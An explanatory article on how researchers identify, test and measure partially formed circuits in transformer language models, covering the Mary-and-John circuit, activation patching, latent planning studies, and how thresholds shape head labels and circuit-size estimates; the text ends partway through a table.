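# Partially formed circuits in neural networks: how to describe, measure and weigh them

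## What is a circuit, and how do researchers show that one exists?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by studying the computations inside it. Developers design the training process, but they do not write the procedure that the finished network follows. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs are good, and researchers then have to work out what procedure those weights carry out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as reverse engineering, in which researchers take the network apart, propose what each part does, and test the proposal.

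A circuit is a small set of components in a neural network that together carry out one recognisable computation. Many of the circuits researchers have found are only partly formed. Some lack a piece, and others work only on certain inputs. Judging these cases requires knowing what a complete circuit would look like and which experiments count as evidence for one.

### Inside a transformer

Most of the research concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and nearly every other language model. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Researchers call this list, as it changes on its way through the network, the residual stream. It works like a shared notepad with one page per token. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer reads the notepad and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026),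 in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as a sum, which in words and without some rescaling steps is:

new stream = old stream + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. At each position, it computes a query and compares it with a key at every position so far. The better a key matches, the more of that position's content the head copies. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. Because every component adds its output to the same stream, researchers can ask what each one contributed.

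After the last layer, the network turns the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities, whose ratios depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, the first token is about 2.7 times as probable.

### Mechanisms, circuits and features

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports a definition from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised so as to produce some phenomenon. In a neural network, the mechanism of a behaviour is the internal parts, and their interactions, that produce it. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections proposed as that mechanism. A circuit can therefore look incomplete because it describes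 the mechanism poorly or because the mechanism itself is incomplete.

A feature is a pattern in the network's activity, often a direction in the space of possible activity, that corresponds to a concept and changes the network's behaviour when a researcher alters it. Williams and colleagues fairly complain that researchers also use the word for the thing represented, such as a curve in an image. Here it means the internal pattern.

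### The circuit for Mary and John

The best-known example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, on a task they named indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". You can solve the task by listing the names, removing any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads, in seven classes, that carry out something close to this method.

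First, at the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend back to the first "John" and write its location into the stream. At the last word, "to", four S-Inhibition Heads (the S stands for the subject, John) read this information and pass it to the Name Mover Heads, which makes them attend less to John. The Name Mover Heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. In a copying test, the name a Name Mover Head read was among its top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

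Two induction heads also help to detect the repetition. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. After a sequence A B … A, it raises the logit of B, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines the type by this behaviour. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, because B's position initially holds no information linking it to A. The previous-token head writes at B's position that A came just before, and the induction head then matches the new A against that record. Unusually, the induction heads in the Mary and John circuit produce a pointer to the first "John", which other heads use.

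The remaining classes fit the recipe less well. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the model's score for the correct name, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Backup Name Mover Heads do little until researchers disable the regular Name Mover Heads.

### Measuring and intervening

To measure this, Wang and colleagues used the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences in the intact model, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this measure to probability because components add to logits roughly linearly, whereas a contribution of 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They advise checking the two logits separately,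 because the difference also moves towards the right answer when an intervention only lowers the wrong answer's logit.

The bluntest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. Later parts of the network may rely on the component's output having a typical non-zero value, so Wang and colleagues did not set each head's output to zero. They replaced it with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This preserves information about the grammar but removes the information that one name occurs twice in the original sentence.

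Activation patching is more precise. The researcher runs the model on one input, saves the activity of a component, and pastes it into a run on another input. Researchers call this an interchange intervention when they use it to test what information the component carries.

In this example, the base is the sentence above, and the source differs from it by one word: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The correct ending for the source is "John". Researchers run the source and save the outputs of the four S-Inhibition Heads at the last word. They then run the base, replace those heads' outputs with the saved ones, and let the later layers compute as usual. John is the repeated name in the base, but if the account of the circuit is right, the saved outputs steer the Name Mover Heads away from Mary. Those heads should then attend to John, and the model's output should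 shift towards "John". If the logit difference were +3.5 on the base, −3.5 on the source and −2.1 after the swap (invented numbers), the swap would have covered (−2.1 − 3.5) / (−3.5 − 3.5) = 0.8 of the distance from base to source.

Patching from a different source sentence can test whether a head carries only the position of the repeated name. In "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", the names are new but the repeated name still comes second. If the head carries only position, pasting in its output from this sentence should change nothing. When Wang and colleagues patched the induction and Duplicate Token Heads from sources that altered the position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads. Sources with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. So these heads carry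 the position of the repeated name and very little about which name it is, which ablation alone could not have shown.

The direction of a patch also matters. Pasting clean activity into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while pasting corrupted activity into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda give the case of two components, A and B, that feed a third. If the third needs both, restoring A alone in a corrupted run does not restore the behaviour, but corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks it. If either one is enough, restoring A alone restores the behaviour, and corrupting A alone does not break it.

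Patching one component at a time also cannot distinguish between some theories of a network, as *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows exactly for idealised cases. Let *a* be the output of an upstream head, with normal value *a₀*, and let *b* be the output of a downstream head, which recomputes to *ma + c* whenever *a* changes. Patching the heads singly only reaches states where *a = a₀* or *b = ma + c*, so the product (*a − a₀*)(*b − ma − c*) is always zero. Two theories that differ by any multiple of that product therefore fit every single-head measurement equally well, but give different predictions when researchers patch both heads together.

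Kadu and colleagues then ran the missing interventions on the link from an S-Inhibition Head to a Name Mover Head. When they changed the S-Inhibition Head but held the Name Mover Head's output fixed, the Name Mover Head's effect on the answer changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. A replication on 24 new prompts also met its preset limits. They call the result exploratory because their comparison with control heads stayed unresolved, but it supports an assumption that the 2022 analysis could not check, at least for the link tested.

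### Three tests of a whole circuit

Single interventions show that a component matters. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for evaluating the circuit as a whole. F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model, and F(C) is the same average when every head outside the circuit C is ablated.

A circuit is faithful if it performs like the model, so that the gap between F(M) and F(C) is small. The gap was 0.46, which means the 26 heads recovered 87% of the model's performance. "Faithfulness" is also used more broadly for how closely a proposed circuit or algorithm matches the network under interventions in general.

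A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still omit backup components. Suppose a model has two identical sub-circuits, either of which can do the task. A circuit that includes only one of them is perfectly faithful but only half complete. To test completeness, researchers remove the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit, C, and the model, M. If the circuit is complete, F(C∖K) should be close to F(M∖K) for every choice of K. There are too many possible sets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. The gaps were small when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but a search that built K one head at a time to maximize the gap found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's original score of 3.56.

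A circuit is minimal if, for each head, there is some set K of other heads such that removing the head after removing K substantially changes performance. Every head passed this test, but the standard was lenient, since the weakest head changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

A circuit can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Wang and colleagues also scored a cruder circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, better than the full 26-head circuit's 0.46, but removing heads at random revealed much more easily that it was incomplete. A high faithfulness score alone is therefore weak evidence that a circuit captures the whole mechanism.

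### Information that is present and information that is used

An easier way to look inside a network is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some fact from the network's activity. If the probe succeeds, the fact is decodable, but the network may not use it.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model trained to count objects and found mismatches in both directions between what probes could read and what affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the total count poorly from the image patches containing objects, but swapping the activity of those patches between images could flip the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes could read the count from the same patches with over 90% accuracy, but swapping their activity no longer changed the answer.

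In language models too, some of the features a probe relies on affect the model's output less than others. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe that separates true from false statements in the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke it down into the features it relies on. When they removed features that the model's output was also sensitive to, 13% to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers flipped, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

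A failed intervention proves less than a successful one. Barez and colleagues point out that a network may behave the same after some information is removed because it holds a second copy or has another route to the answer. The Mary and John circuit has such a route. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over. It would be wrong to conclude from this that the Name Mover Heads do nothing.

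### The clean algorithm, and why most findings fall short of it

All these tests are based on an ideal in which the network implements a clean algorithm, such as listing the names and removing the repeated one. Every part would have a name and a function, the explanation would cover every input that poses the task, and every intervention would have the effect expected from the algorithm.

The Mary and John circuit is among the most closely studied in any language model, and it falls short on each count. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs unexplained, though the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed. Inserting the sentence "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something makes both names occur twice, and the model then prefers the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. The head-by-head search for K found interventions whose effects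 the circuit predicts badly.

Circuit descriptions fall short partly because of the networks themselves. Sharkey and colleagues stress that networks do not divide naturally into heads and neurons, since a single head or neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations. There may be no part with a single function at that level of description, and Williams and colleagues doubt that any one level is the true one. Networks also have redundant pathways, and their circuits change during training.

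The circuit that researchers find depends partly on their method. A patch reveals only what differs between the two inputs. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, swapping between a sentence about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden finds the components that tell the two leaders apart but misses whatever establishes that the answer should be a country. Different discovery methods can also return different circuits for the same behaviour. Barez and colleagues conclude that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and estimate that a circuit typically explains roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in behaviour.

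## In what ways can a mechanism be only partly there?

A circuit might explain only 70% of a behaviour for several reasons. The mechanism may lack a part, fail on some inputs, or operate alongside another mechanism that produces the rest of the behaviour. Researchers describe all these cases as partial, but each requires a different experiment, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

### Six kinds of partial mechanism

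Some mechanisms lack a part. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how language models label sentences from a dozen examples in the prompt, with arbitrary labels such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. About twenty attention heads record the class of each example sentence at the label that follows it. About ninety later heads compare the class of the new sentence with those records and retrieve the matching label. Another signal, the gate, switches this retrieval on when some label has appeared more than once. When Gao and Gao trained a small transformer from scratch, it developed the recording and retrieval parts, but it developed the gate only if training penalised retrieval.

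Other mechanisms have their parts, but their signal is too weak to determine the output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found this in mid-sized Qwen-3 models, which often output "a" before a word that needs "an". These models contain features that favour "an", and amplifying those features makes the right answer much more probable. But many weak components can together determine the output. No single head in Gao and Gao's circuit adds more than 0.2 to the log-probability of the answer, so a margin of 1.3 takes at least seven heads, and the circuit has more than enough of them.

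A mechanism can also work on some inputs and hardly at all on others. Hanna and Ameisen's 14-billion-parameter model usually chooses correctly between "a" and "an". In the equivalent Spanish task, with "el" and "la", none of their models chose "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and few of the relevant features were active.

Circuit descriptions can have the same limitation. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and Zhang, 2026) compared several proposed circuits for the Mary and John task with the full GPT-2 small model. The circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong, so they explain its successes much better than its mistakes.

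Two mechanisms may each do part of a task. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports that in networks trained to sort, the first layer can contribute directly to the output and can also pass the second layer information that narrows its search.

Some mechanisms appear in some training runs but not in others that differ only in the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. In the sorting study, the type of solution depended on the seed.

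Finally, a network may hold the information for a computation that it does not carry out. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal. In some models, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activity at that position with activity from a prompt that led to a different animal. The output switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases, so the information was decodable but had little effect on the output.

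A mechanism can be partly there when the steps of its computation develop at different times. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) divides a lookup like the induction head's into three steps: recording which token came before, matching it, and carrying the answer forward. The recording step becomes usable first, so for a while the network holds records it cannot yet use properly.

A single test can fail to distinguish these kinds. If an ablation changes nothing, the information may be unused, or a backup may have taken over, as in the Mary and John circuit. If the network fails on an input, a part may be missing or merely weak. Amplifying the signal helps tell a weak part from a missing one, because multiplying a weak signal by five may restore the behaviour, but a missing signal stays at zero.

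### A worked case: planning for "an accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen studied latent planning, which happens in a network's internal activity and not in the text it writes. They say that a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to output that word or concept at some point after the next token.
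- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

For example, a model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would meet the first condition. But the second condition fails because the representation has not shaped the context, since "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was called.

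In their main task, a single token can show backward planning. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should continue with "an", because the next word should be "accountant". It has to choose the article before it writes the noun that determines it. The test has 458 such descriptions of professions and objects, each preceded by a completed example. The correct article is "an" for 105 of them.

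The tested models had 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters (0.6B to 14B). All of them output "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, which is unsurprising because "a" is the more common article. Recall of "an", meaning the share of cases needing "an" in which the model output it, depended heavily on model size. It was zero for the 0.6B and 1.7B models, which always output "a", then rose through the 4B and 8B models and exceeded 0.8 at 14B.

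Poor subtraction does not fully explain why the small models failed. In a similar task with "is" and "are", they subtracted correctly but did not use the result to choose the verb, writing phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen examined the models with transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate each MLP but express its activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In the 14B model, features for accounting activate features that favour the word "accountant". These in turn activate features that favour "a" or "an", and "an" ends up more likely than "a".

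They then identified planning features automatically. A feature qualified if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either raised the logit of the planned word (or its beginning) or had that word in five of the ten texts that activated it most.

Two interventions tested whether these features matter:

- **Ablation:** on sentences that a model had got right, they set its planning features to zero. The probability of the correct article fell, but only where that article was "an".
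- **Amplification:** on sentences that a model had got wrong, they multiplied its planning features by five. The probability of "an" rose sharply where it was correct, including in the 4B and 8B models. Sentences needing "a" hardly changed.

The asymmetry makes sense if "a" is the default, because a model then needs a plan only to override it. As a control, Hanna and Ameisen repeated both interventions on the same number of randomly chosen features active at the same position. Setting these to zero occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them by five did not help.

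The planning features depend on the intermediate ones, as the proposed circuit requires. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature might instead raise the logit of "an" directly. They amplified the planning features while holding all other features fixed, so that only direct effects remained. The benefit of amplification disappeared, and the intervention did harm as often as good.

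Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word, which would involve no planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same pattern appears in "there is 1 dog left", which is much harder to see as one word.

They call the circuits in the 4B and 8B models nascent, and suggest two ways such a circuit could fail. Too few planning features may be active, or the connections from those features to the article features may be missing. They tested the first possibility by counting active planning features on sentences that needed "an". The two smallest models had very few. The 4B and 8B models had many when they succeeded and markedly fewer when they failed. The 14B model had many whether it succeeded or failed.

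The amplification test fits this explanation. Multiplying the features by five could help only if some were already active and the connections beyond them worked at least partly. But a fivefold signal is far stronger than normal, so the connections may still be weaker than in the 14B model. The evidence from the count is also only correlational, and it does not explain the 14B model's remaining errors. The mechanism in the 4B and 8B models is best described as partial in two ways: it works on some inputs, and on the others it is present but not active enough.

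### Rhyming couplets: forward planning without much backward planning

Choosing between "a" and "an" requires planning only one word ahead. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported longer planning in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model had features for "rabbit" active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. In a test on 25 poems, injecting a feature for another word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that the original study found features for the planned word in only about half the poems.

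Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in Qwen-3. They generated 985 first lines on 43 topics and had each model complete the couplets. The 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time.

The rhyming circuit acts mostly near the end of the second line. Features for "near the end of a line of poetry" become active there and make attention heads attend to the end of the first line. The heads bring forward features for the rhyme sound, which make a rhyming word more likely.

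To test forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and amplified those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The larger models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. This is a substantial effect, given that they normally rhyme about 60% of the time, so the stored rhyme features influence a word several tokens later.

Backward planning would also require the model to word the second line so that it leads to the new rhyme. The researchers took the original second line and the one written under the intervention, removed the last word from each, and let the model finish both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It reached that rhyme about equally often from either line. In the larger models, the intervention had changed the wording more than random sampling would, but the new wording did not make the new rhyme easier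 to reach.

In a small minority of couplets, however, features for a particular word, such as "night", were active in the 14B model before the phrase "in the night" was complete. When Hanna and Ameisen amplified such features in ordinary stories, only about 10% of the 14B model's outputs contained the target word, stayed coherent and adapted the words before it. They conclude that models learn to plan task by task, starting with common and simple cases.

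### Is planning universal or rare?

Two other studies seem to disagree completely. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and called implicit planning "a universal mechanism". *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested 14 models and found that only one, Google's Gemma-3-27B, made causal use of rhyme information at the line break.

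Ma and Rui distinguish two properties that a position in the text can have. A position has a planning-compatible representation if a probe can predict the coming rhyme word from it much better than from other positions. It is a causally active planning site if replacing its activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme makes the model switch to that rhyme.

Probing found rhyme information at the line break in the largest models of all three families Ma and Rui tested (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3). Their interventions gave different results. They used pairs of first lines, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear", and replaced the activity at one position in every layer. The table shows the share of second lines that then took the other rhyme.

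| Model | Replacing the last word of line one | Replacing the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In Gemma-3-27B, a few attention heads carry the rhyme to the line break. Ma and Rui found that patching up to three of them had almost no effect, but patching five redirected 46% of the lines. Replacing the whole residual stream at the best single layer redirected 63%. Each percentage comes from only five pairs of prompts with twenty samples each, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the contrast between 67% and 1% or 2% is too large for the small sample to explain.

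Maar and colleagues used another method and found much the same pattern in where interventions work. They computed the average difference in activity between lines with two different rhymes and added it at a single position. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but adding it at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma3 27B and in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

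Maar and colleagues differ from Ma and Rui on whether an effect at the last word of the first line shows planning. Maar and colleagues define forward planning as creating a representation at an earlier position that encodes properties of a later word, and an effect at that word meets this definition. Ma and Rui's formal definition of a planning site would arguably include it too, but they describe these models as conditioning on the rhyme word and base their main claim on the line break.

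Ma and Rui's caution seems right. The model has to read the first rhyme word from some position, and changing "fright" to "fear" there changes the poem to be completed. A model that selected its rhyme only at the last moment would therefore switch as well. The same applies to Hanna and Ameisen's forward-planning result for couplets, which is why their second condition matters.

Maar and colleagues do have separate evidence of backward planning. They deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then let the model fill in the missing word. In every model, the word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. A model could pass this test to some extent without planning, because if it keeps writing until a rhyming word fits, the line it leaves will suit a rhyming word. But their interventions also changed words in the middle of the line. When steered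 towards words like "light", Gemma2 9B replaced "where true joy will sing" with "bathed in a golden light".

In their stricter test, Hanna and Ameisen checked whether the changed wording helps the model reach the new rhyme. They kept the first line and the steering in place, and these already pushed the model towards that rhyme, which may have hidden a modest contribution from the wording. So one test can detect a slight tendency to prepare while the stricter one finds little sign of strong preparation.

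The results for "a" and "an" differ for a similar reason. Maar and colleagues found that steering towards a new answer shifted the choice of article in all 23 models. They used easy questions and put examples of both articles in the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models choose the right article unaided, and their smallest models never output "an". A model can respond to an intervention and still fail the task, as the 4B and 8B models do.

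Jacopin tested the line break again in small open models and found that it had little influence on the rhyme. In Gemma 2 2B, activity at the line break differs depending on the last word of the previous line. But replacing all of that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention. Jacopin describes planning at this site as "not recovered" rather than refuted, because the models were much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

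Even Gemma-3-27B relies only partly on the line break to rhyme. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to either the line break or the last word, the model still rhymed well, but it failed when they blocked both. So a position can hold unused information in one model and be one of two positions that another model relies on.

The dispute over whether planning is universal is mostly about definitions. It is still unclear to what extent models such as Qwen-3 prepare for a line's ending midway through the line. Running both backward-planning tests on the same couplets would help answer this.

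## How much depends on where the line between circuit and no circuit is drawn?

Interpretability researchers often use a threshold to turn a continuous measurement into a yes-or-no label. Hanna and Ameisen did this to identify planning features, and a slightly stricter rule might have given them fewer features and a weaker-looking circuit. The threshold hardly matters if every component scores very high or very low. But partial mechanisms often produce scores in between, and then the label can depend as much on the threshold as on the network.

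### Labelling a single head

The simplest case is the label on one attention head. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, labelled heads in three open language models, each with about a billion active parameters. The test sequences are random tokens that contain a pair A B, then filler, then A again. From the second A, an induction head should attend to B. Xu divides a head's attention to that position by a baseline, roughly what an unrelated position receives, and calls the ratio selectivity. Xu assigns a head to a class, such as induction or previous-token, if its highest selectivity exceeds 30, and counts it as part of the induction circuit at 50 or the previous-token circuit at 100.

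Xu's companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), explains where these numbers come from. The limit for previous-token heads is higher because their selectivity tends to be much higher. The limit of 50 comes from an experiment on one model, Pythia 410M. When Xu zeroed the output of every head with an induction selectivity of at least 50, the model's accuracy on the test sequences fell to 0%. Xu then applied the same limit to other models and only later checked it there by repeating the ablation at several limits.

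The size of the induction circuit in Pythia 1B, which has 128 heads, depends heavily on this choice:

| Minimum selectivity | Heads that pass |
|---|---|
| About 2 (the noise level) | 33 |
| 10 | 11 |
| 30 | 6 |
| 50 | 3 |

To find the noise level, Xu measured selectivity for randomly chosen positions, and 99% of those scores were below about 2. The 33 heads that score above 2 probably do attend to the right position more than chance would predict, but this doesn't show that they affect the model's answers. Xu therefore uses a cutoff of 2 to select heads for further testing, where it is important not to miss any, and a cutoff of 50 for claims about which heads belong to the circuit.

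The ablations partly support the limit of 50. In Pythia 1B, removing the three heads above it has 94% of the full effect, and Xu concludes that the complete circuit is the six heads above 30. But the intact model completes only about 4% of these sequences correctly, so the missing 6% of the effect is about five sequences out of 2,000, which is weak evidence for choosing six heads over three. The best limit also varied between models. In OLMo 1B, two heads above 100 were enough, while in OLMoE the limits of 30 and 50 selected the same four heads.

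Moving the limit cannot help if the score measures the wrong thing. One head in OLMoE attends to earlier copies of the current token, which is a step in induction, but its induction selectivity never rises above 1, so no sensible limit on that score would include it. Yet when Xu ablated the head, accuracy on the induction task fell by 3.2 percentage points, from about 5%. Ablating random heads in the same layer lowered it by about 0.5 points.

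Other researchers use different scores and different kinds of rule. In 2022, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* introduced the prefix-matching score, a head's average attention to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and plotted the scores as a continuous distribution. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reported that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B, or roughly 30 of 1,024, score at least 0.3, and some reach 0.98. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) required a head to be in the top 5% on both prefix matching and copying, and found only seven induction heads in a later version of the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) took the 50 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores.

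Rules based on rank can select heads even in a model that has learned nothing. A "top 50" rule always returns 50 heads. The double 5% rule is stricter, but if the two scores were unrelated, two or three of 1,024 heads would still pass by chance. A fixed minimum score avoids this problem, but the same score may mean different things in different models.

Papers use different thresholds for retrieval heads, which copy relevant passages from a long text. A head's score is roughly the share of the answer's tokens for which it attends most strongly to the matching token in the source passage. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) counts a head as a retrieval head at a score of 0.01, and *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) uses a similar score with a default threshold of 0.1. The second paper notes that the number of retrieval heads "is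 not a fixed quantity", because it depends on the threshold and the length of the text. In the model OLMo, the number ranged from 81 to 95 across sets of test texts.

Some conclusions hold even when the line is drawn differently. When *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* compared two ways of detecting retrieval heads in a Qwen model, the two lists shared only 22% of their heads. Yet the effect under study, which concerns how models encode token positions, was negative in Qwen and positive in OLMo with either list. Xu also found that a model's early induction heads overlap little with its final ones, for limits from 30 to 100. A threshold can therefore support a claim about a group of heads even when it is uncertain how many heads are in the group or whether any particular head belongs to it.

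### Circuit size

Thresholds also determine how large a circuit appears to be. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, define circuit size using interchange interventions on sets of attention heads. An intervention succeeds if the model then prefers the source sentence's answer to the base sentence's. The success rate of a set S, written μ(S), is the share of sentence pairs on which this happens. If μ(S) exceeds a threshold τ, the set is sufficient. Circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest sufficient set:

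M(τ) = the smallest |S| for which μ(S) > τ

Success rates can change gradually, but circuit size is a whole number, so it jumps when a rate crosses the threshold. The invented rates below show this for a model at three points in training.

| Best single head | Best pair | Size at τ = 0.90 | Size at τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.96 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.89 | 0.96 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.30 | 0.96 | 2 | 2 |

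In the first row, the circuit has one head or two, depending on the threshold. From the first row to the second, the best head's rate drops by only 0.02, but the circuit doubles in size at the lower threshold. From the second row to the third, the rate drops by 0.59, which matters far more, but the size stays the same.

Real circuits can lie just as close to the threshold. He and colleagues tested every subset of the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, using 2,048 sentence pairs. The best single head succeeded on 7% of pairs, the best two on 47%, the best three on 90.5% and the best four on 98.2%. The circuit therefore has three heads at a threshold of 90% and four at 95%, and would already have four at 91%.

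The three heads are all S-Inhibition Heads from Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit. The counts of three and 26 are consistent because a swap only has to deliver a new signal about which name to avoid, and the other heads still produce that signal and act on it. A sufficient set is the smallest group that can redirect the answer, and it is usually much smaller than the mechanism that produces the answer.

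### Jumps during one training run

Circuit size can change during training even when the model's accuracy barely does. He and colleagues examined a model with the same architecture as GPT-2 small at five checkpoints in the second half of its training. Accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%. The best pair of heads had success rates of 95.8%, 93.7%, 94.4%, 94.0% and 96.3%, in order. At a threshold of 0.95, the circuit grew from two heads to three and later shrank back to two. At 0.90, two heads would have been enough at all five checkpoints.

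They found larger changes in Pythia-160m, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. From training step 20,000 to the final step, 143,000, its accuracy on the Mary and John task stayed between 94% and 100%. Over the same period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. The smallest sufficient set they found at a threshold of 0.90 grew unevenly from one head to five, changing size twelve times between consecutive checkpoints.

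The best single head could redirect the answer 93% of the time at the peak and 29% by the end, a fall too large to be an effect of the threshold. But seven of the twelve jumps were between one head and more than one, so the best head's rate crossed the 0.90 threshold each time. Since that rate peaked at 93%, the circuit counted as a single head only when the rate was within three points of the threshold. Several of these jumps may therefore reflect small fluctuations rather than a reorganisation of the network.

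The jumps that involved more than one head are also less certain. He and colleagues tested all 144 heads individually, but found larger sets with a search that may have missed some smaller sufficient ones.

The same pattern appeared across ten training runs and four tasks. He and colleagues compared 161 pairs of successive checkpoints at which accuracy was high and differed by less than two points. Circuit size changed in 106 pairs for at least one of the thresholds 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. Checking three thresholds makes finding a change more likely, but size still changed in 66 pairs at 0.90 alone. The head with the largest average effect changed in only 21 pairs, so circuit size is much less stable than the identity of the most important head. Circuit size also differs between runs that vary only in their seed.

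Circuit size and the number of labelled heads can give very different impressions of the same model. Xu labelled two induction heads among the 30 most specialised heads in Pythia-160m. In the same model, He and colleagues found no sufficient set of up to 12 heads for an induction task at a threshold of 0.90, although the model answered 99.2% of the prompts correctly. A head only has to show the right attention pattern to be labelled, whereas a sufficient set of heads has to overturn the model's answer despite the contributions of all the other heads.

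### Why evidence costs more near the threshold

Researchers can calculate a success rate exactly for a fixed list of prompts, but they usually want the rate for all prompts of that type, which they have to estimate from a sample. It becomes much harder to tell from a sample whether the true rate is above or below the threshold as the two get closer.

Suppose that the threshold is 0.90 and a particular set of heads has a true success rate of 0.92. A researcher wants to be able to say that the set passes, with at most a 5% chance of saying so if it does not. The hardest alternative to rule out is a true rate of exactly 0.90. A successful trial is slightly more likely if the rate is 0.92 than if it is 0.90, so it adds ln(0.92/0.90) ≈ 0.022 to the evidence that the set passes. A failed trial is less likely at 0.92, so it subtracts ln(0.10/0.08) ≈ 0.223. With 92% successes and 8% failures, the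 average gain per trial is:

0.92 × 0.0220 − 0.08 × 0.2231 ≈ 0.0024

He and colleagues call this quantity the information distance, D\*, between the true mechanism and the nearest one for which the claim would be false. They prove that any method that is sure to confirm a true claim eventually, and that wrongly confirms a false one with probability at most α, needs on average at least

ln(1/α) / D\*

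trials. Here α is 0.05, so ln(1/α) is about 3.0, and the minimum is about 1,260 trials. The table gives the minimum for other true rates with the same threshold and the same α.

| True success rate | Gap to the threshold | Minimum average number of trials |
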